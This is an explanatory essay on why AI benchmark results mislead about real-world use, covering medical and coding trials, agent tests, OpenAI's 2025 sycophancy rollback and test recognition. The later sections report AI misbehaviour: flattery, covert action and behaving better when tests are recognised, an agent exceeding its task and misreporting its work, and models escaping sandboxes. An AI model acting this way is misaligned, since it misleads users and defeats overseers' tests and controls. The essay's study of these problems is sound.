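After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). If 20% of beginners succeed at a task without a language model, the central estimate is that 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%.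 So language models might have mildly hindered people, or they might have more than doubled the success rate. The analysis gives an 86% probability that they helped at least a little. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

This uncertainty matters more than it would for an ordinary product. A government that wrongly concludes that models don't help beginners with dangerous biology may drop a precaution it needs, while a hospital that makes the same mistake about a chatbot loses a useful tool. Hong and colleagues think the average benefit in 2025 was probably modest, but they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

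The difficulties resembled those in Oxford. On one task the models often gave wrong recommendations, which a beginner lacks the knowledge to notice. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

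Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough, and that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined person with better training might gain more. But the trial simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory and materials, so success in it would not show that someone could do the whole job alone.

### Newer models and better questions

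Both trials tested models that companies have since replaced. Bean and colleagues call their result a lower bound and say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks will help real users. Newer models have not always done well even when tested without users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. When a borderline case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

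Changing the interface might fix the conversation even if a better model does not. In one randomised trial, laypeople who used a good symptom-checking app raised their accuracy in choosing a level of care from 53.2% to 64.5%, while people who used a language model did not improve. Such apps typically ask set questions and end with a recommendation, so users do not have to work out what to mention or which of several suggestions to believe. Another trial, by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, compares laypeople who use the DeepSeek chatbot with those who use a search engine, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed.

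Developers can also train a chatbot to ask more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary model with a version that seeks more context before it answers, and rated the second more helpful. But people may rate a conversation as helpful even if it leaves them with the wrong idea.

The most encouraging result with real patients comes from the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested it between April and November 2025 with 98 people who had booked an appointment about a new problem, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. They caught one invented statement and added clinical information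 in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that AMIE's list of suggestions included the patient's eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Doctors read the transcript before 44 of the visits and said it had helped them prepare for 33 of those visits.

AMIE's design addresses both of the problems in the Oxford trial. The chatbot asks the questions, so patients don't have to know which symptoms matter, and a doctor decides which of its suggestions to believe. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study took place at one hospital, was funded by Google's parent company and had no comparison group. It therefore cannot show that patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment. All the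 patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the study also did not test whether AMIE can tell people at home when they need one.

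## Coding and office-work agents

Unlike a chatbot that advises a patient, a coding agent makes changes itself, and someone else then decides whether to keep them. Software seems an easy field for AI to enter because the work is already on a computer and developers can check much of it by running it. Companies now sell agents that read a project's code, edit its files and run commands for hours. These agents score well on benchmarks, but it has been much harder to find out how much time they save or how much useful software results.

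### How tests score a repair

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023. Its problems come from twelve open-source projects written in the programming language Python. In such a project, anyone can report a fault by opening an *issue* and propose a change to the code by opening a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

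OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring:

1. The agent receives the text of a real issue and the project's code from before anyone had fixed it.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The evaluators run one set of tests that failed on the old code and should pass if the fault is gone, and another set that passed before and should still pass if nothing else has broken.
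4. The repair counts as correct only if every test passes.

Maintainers also want code that other people can read, that follows the project's conventions and that comes with documentation and new tests. The benchmark's tests come from one particular human repair, so they may check for details that another good repair would lack.

### Two audits

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair, which it released as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.

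They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail of the original repair. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read a certain kind of annotation. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In other cases, the tests covered more than the issue described. One human repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The benchmark described only one but tested all three.

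The 59.4% applies only to the hardest problems. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

Models sometimes passed the flawed problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning correctly gave the approximate software version that had introduced it. Given a hint or just a problem's identification number, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original repairs, sometimes word for word. Their training data had evidently included some of the answers, which researchers call *contamination*. The Decoder, a news site, points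 out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which its rivals do well. But OpenAI published worked examples that outsiders can check.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least about a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete repair, and models may have guessed or remembered what others required.

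### Would a maintainer accept it?

A score can be too low because correct repairs fail the tests, and too high because poor repairs pass them. METR, a Californian research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the second problem. It paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 repairs by five models released in 2024 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

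They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in what they accept, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs passed every test but broke something else or did not fix the fault. Failures became less serious as models improved. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many repairs that would have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for their quality.

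METR's reviewers seldom thought the tests too strict. They looked at repairs that had failed the tests for 27 issues and would have accepted a repair for only one of those issues, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%. However, the two examples OpenAI describes in detail come from projects that METR did not cover, and a maintainer may refuse a repair that works. The sample of 27 issues is also too small to settle how often the tests reject good work.

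METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Still, the result shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent could take over 60% of a project's repairs.

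### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

A maintainer's verdict on a finished repair doesn't show whether an agent saves time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks.

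The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's models from early 2025. The outcome was the change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1 .$$

The developers forecast an $S$ of −24%, but the measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed 80. Economists and machine-learning experts forecast even larger savings, of almost 40%.

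The developers were free to ignore the tools whenever they expected no benefit, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had judged the tools correctly. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but misjudged the effect of AI.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. The tools also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, states without qualification that checking and fixing code took more time than the AI saved. Becker and colleagues call their evidence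 about causes speculative because the trial was too small to test each one.

An earlier trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), found the opposite. Programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 56% faster, according to Lobentanzer, and had underestimated the benefit. They did not have to fit the server into an existing project, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar servers. The two results can both be right, because the earlier trial measured how fast people can produce new code, whereas Becker and colleagues measured how fast experts can change old code to a standard their peers will accept.

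Doctors, like programmers, can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Lobentanzer describes studies of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe saved five minutes per consultation. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors in Los Angeles, Microsoft's scribe had no statistically significant effect on time spent writing notes, while a competitor's reduced that time by 9.5%. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. In another study, 86.5% of 252 doctors thought they were spending less time on notes, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved any.

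These results are a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much faster AI has made them. METR (2026) still runs such surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that a trial can't, but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimates are far from the first trial's 19% slowdown.

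METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. One said that doing so had become "like trying to get across the city walking". Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

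A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, seven would take 90 minutes each and three would take 20, cutting the total from 1,000 minutes to 690, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the seven 90-minute tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

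An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. This is a guess about data nobody collected, but it suggests that selection alone does not necessarily hide an enormous benefit.

Some developers also started an agent on one task and did something else while it ran, so it was unclear how much time to count. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR is redesigning its studies. It believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though its trial is only weak evidence for how much.

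### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks are harder for agents partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is

$$P = p^n .$$

If an agent has a probability $p = 0.98$ of getting each step right, its chance of getting all 50 steps right is $P = 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so it would fail nearly two-thirds of the time.

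The formula assumes that every error is final, but a programmer who makes a typing mistake usually sees an error message and corrects it. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance becomes

$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n .$$

With $r = 0.9$, the chance of completing the 50 steps rises to $0.998^{50}$, or about 90%, although the agent makes just as many mistakes as before. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than a slightly lower error rate. Dependence between steps can also reduce the chance of success, because an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may carry out the next 49 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

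An agent can recover from an error only if it gets some sign that the error happened. Programming provides many such signs, since faulty code can crash or fail a test. An agent that draws a floor plan or sets a price may get no such warning.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Much of this work has no automatic test. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

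At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were mostly low-priced, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators rated 45.6% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. In one example, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking required viewing a building from several angles or playing a game.

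The best score then rose about sixfold in eight months, partly because the evaluators also improved the software through which the models work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.3% for its Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. The 2.5% figure is therefore out of date, but the best model still fails about five projects in six.

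Agents do better on professional tasks whose results evaluators can verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries in 13 industry groups. The best agent on its leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%. The tasks differ in too many ways for this result to show the effect of verifiability alone.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, but in ordinary office work someone first has to find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but note that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

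### A shop in an office

Anthropic tested a less tidy job in *Project Vend* (2025). The company and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and answered customers by message, while people did the physical work.

The model was good at finding suppliers, but its shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. No single decision was difficult, but customers could keep asking until they got what they wanted, and setting a price too low didn't trigger an error.

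In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, including records of what each item had cost. Anthropic made the model check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The company also added a second agent as chief executive, which seems to have helped little. The shop expanded to other cities and mostly stopped losing money. But the model was still willing to consider a contract for future deliveries of onions, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a version in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

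Anthropic's employees and the reporters were unusually keen to trick the shop, so its losses do not predict how it would do with ordinary customers. The improvement came from better models and from procedures, which helped the models much as a till and a price list help a human shop assistant. The procedures worked less well against people who deliberately looked for cases the rules did not cover.

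### More code, but how much more software?

By 2026, agents were doing a large share of the coding at the companies that build them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Somebody had accepted that code, so part of METR's objection to test scores does not apply to this figure. But Anthropic was counting its own product's work, and the figure does not measure how long people spent giving instructions and reviewing the results, or how much of the code they would have written without Claude.

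Studies of other companies find smaller effects. Lobentanzer cites experiments in which developers with Copilot completed 12.9 to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% more at Accenture, a consulting firm. The number of pull requests is an imperfect measure, because a developer can split the same work into more of them.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose coding takes 36% of the total working time, a share invented here to fit the result, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The time per release then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was, so the same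 people can produce about 30% more releases. It may also be that nobody needed to release some of the extra code.

The gap between laboratory and real-world results has narrowed most in getting a program to work at all. Agents now complete many repairs and some whole projects that were beyond them in early 2025, and the slowdown in METR's first trial is no longer a good guide to current tools. Much of the remaining difficulty now falls on the people who review changes and fit them into larger systems. Downloads have stayed flat, so even if review became effortless, developers might produce more software without finding more people who want it.

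Research has a similar problem with review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge an alternative to their own work harshly. But they were judging whether the work answered the question, which no set of tests could have determined.

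## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests, April 2025

Programmers can check much of a coding agent's work by running it, but they can't check most conversations this way, so chatbot developers rely partly on whether users like the replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked the new version. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged harmful ideas. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to praise, agree with or reassure a user more than the facts justify.

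### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. To update a model, the company first trains it to imitate good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest case, the total reward for a reply $y$ is a weighted sum of the separate scores $r_k$:

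$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y).$$

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If a change raises that weight to 35%, the honest reply still wins, by 0.695 to 0.64. But a second change of the same size raises it to 50%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI did not disclose its weights,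 so outsiders cannot check how much the approval ratings contributed.

### The checks before release

OpenAI tested the model offline on stored questions about mathematics, coding, general conversation and other subjects, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned users who wanted help causing harm. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a small live trial that compares a new version with the old one. Users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product suggested that people liked the new model.

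Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the company had not explicitly made part of their testing. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

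OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

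### Why a trial with real users missed it

OpenAI's trial of the model measured the wrong outcome. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up immediately and discover the problem weeks later, if at all. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Distribution shift is a poor explanation for this failure, because the trial involved ordinary users asking their own questions.

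The trial also relied on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in it. The COVID-19 networks had a similar advantage, because their test images came from the same two sources as their training images.

A small trial can also miss rare harm that affects many people after release. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if the update gave dangerous encouragement to one in 100,000 of them, it would affect 5,000 people a week. Even if the trial included one of them, the average rating would hardly change.

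Long-term effects cannot be the whole explanation, though, since users complained within days. Many people evidently disliked the flattery as soon as they noticed it. The average can still favor the new version if a larger number of people mildly prefer it. User ratings remain useful, and OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

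### Did later models flatter less?

OpenAI's models became less likely to praise users openly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier study that rated the intensity of praise in 20-turn conversations with simulated users. In ChatGPT, the average was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for its successor, GPT-5.

Google's models did not improve steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The difference between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3.0 was not statistically significant.

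Klem and Peters looked for less obvious forms of sycophancy, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. In 1,000 of the posts, readers had decided that the writer was at fault. A language model scored the chatbots' replies for reassuring the writer, softening criticism or accepting a one-sided account. Klem and Peters also presented 1,000 other disputes from each side, and counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it told each side that it was not at fault.

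They ran every test through both the consumer website and the *application programming interface* (API), the connection that software developers use. Across all four measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 63.6% of cases through the API and 81.6% on the website. Claude's rate rose from 45.4% to 63.8%, and Gemini's from 47.1% to 57.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 68.3% to 60.5%, mainly because it cleared both sides of a dispute much less often on the website.

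Some of the behaviour that Klem and Peters counted may be ordinary kindness, and Reddit's verdicts are not a moral standard. These objections do not explain the gap between the website and the API, because the posts and scoring were the same for both. An earlier review found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through the API, so most of this research measures a somewhat different product from the one the public uses.

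Short tests also miss sycophancy. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who persistently defended either a false factual claim or a stereotype, arguing with each chatbot for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often models failed to maintain the correct position within 5 turns and within 25.

| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
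|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, which may have favoured it, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The Oxford trial's simulated patients were a poor substitute for human ones. Few real people would argue for 25 turns, but several of the rates are already high after five.

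In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in at turn 12, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Where Tang and colleagues had access to a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies in which the model gave in, depending on the model and subject. Many of the errors would therefore have occurred even if these models had been taught more facts.

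### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" when tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The report also notes that nobody can anticipate every failure. For example, people have bypassed models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

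The gap also arises because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. When evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 model unrealistic tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that the tasks made no sense and might be a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

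Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. A model may solve a programming problem in the same way whether or not it detects that the problem comes from a benchmark. But a safety test can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises one. Let $m$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, and $a$ the share of test cases it recognises. If it never misbehaves in those cases, the test measures

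$$m_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,m .$$

Suppose $m$ is 10% and the model recognises one test case in ten. The measured rate is 9%, which is close to $m$. If further training raises recognition to 50% and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 5%. The developer would think the training had almost halved the problem, but the model would behave as badly as before in real use.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, raised this possibility in 2025. After they trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, the models did so less often in tests, but they also became more aware of their situation, including whether they might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that this awareness may account for part of the apparent improvement. Separately, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model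 was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)).

It is hard to measure how well models recognise tests, because comparisons between them depend heavily on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' ranking could change depending on which model had produced the real-use transcripts, and a prompt that worked well for one model could leave another performing little better than chance.

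One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. In 2026, OpenAI described a method that replays the beginnings of past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. The company analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour (OpenAI's *Deployment simulation*). *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Models also judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real ones.

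These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own method, and a replayed conversation cannot show how a person would respond to the new reply or what would happen over the following weeks. The method might have revealed the flattery in April 2025, but only if someone had thought to count flattering replies.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Ordinary testing can still find serious problems before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human supervision, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so and misreported what it had done (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did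 not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. The model would probably have scored higher than its predecessor on a test that measured only how many tasks it finished.

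The bad result is also harder to dismiss than a good one would have been, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. But a model might instead take more liberties in a setting it treats as unreal, in which case the test would make it look worse than it is. OpenAI has not published enough about the tests to rule this out, and because it withheld the model, nobody can compare the results with ordinary use.

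OpenAI had stronger reasons for caution in September 2026 than in April 2025, because a model could now affect outside systems before the company had decided whether to release it. Its models had recently escaped from test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around a network restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

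## Systems that transferred, and what separates them from the rest

Some AI systems have worked well outside the laboratory, including a program that checked computer orders in the 1980s, neural networks that read bank cheques in the 1990s, and software that helps Swedish radiologists look for breast cancer.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their computers' parts from a long list, so most orders were unique, and some lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for it, which DEC called XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives an unusually frank account of the system's first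 two years.

A typical machine had about 90 components, and configuring it took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each. That makes $3^{1000}$ possible sequences, a 478-digit number and the kind of combinatorial explosion that Lighthill warned about. XCON needed very little search, because the steps can be ordered so that a program with enough knowledge never has to undo one.

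The April 1979 prototype of XCON had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had 750 rules. The special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task, much as Bar-Hillel warned in describing the 80% fallacy.

DEC then had six experts check XCON's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and later about an hour on each. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not work out. McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the faults after each batch of ten orders. People at DEC expected that XCON would soon be right on at least 90% of orders.

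From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data entry error, and a mistake by the person reporting. The first three were faults in XCON's own rules and data, and they affected roughly 24% of orders, about the same as the 12 mistakes in 50 orders that the experts had found. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one order can contain several mistakes and the factories checked less thoroughly. Still, the error rate in the factories seems to have stayed near the one the experts measured, without the expected improvement. Correcting a dozen mistakes had little effect on the next few thousand orders because, as McDermott put it, XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

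XCON stayed in use despite its mistakes because a former technical editor checked its diagrams and passed only the correct ones to the technicians. A mistake usually took up only some of the editor's time, and each reported mistake helped DEC correct the program.

The factory also needed something different from what the developers had built. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons it had been developed. But the factory preferred to assemble what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagrams for these orders were useless. McDermott and two DEC employees changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the affected parts, which took less than a month's work.

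XCON kept growing:

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite that removed duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | More models of computer |
| 1987 | 6,200 | New products and further additions |

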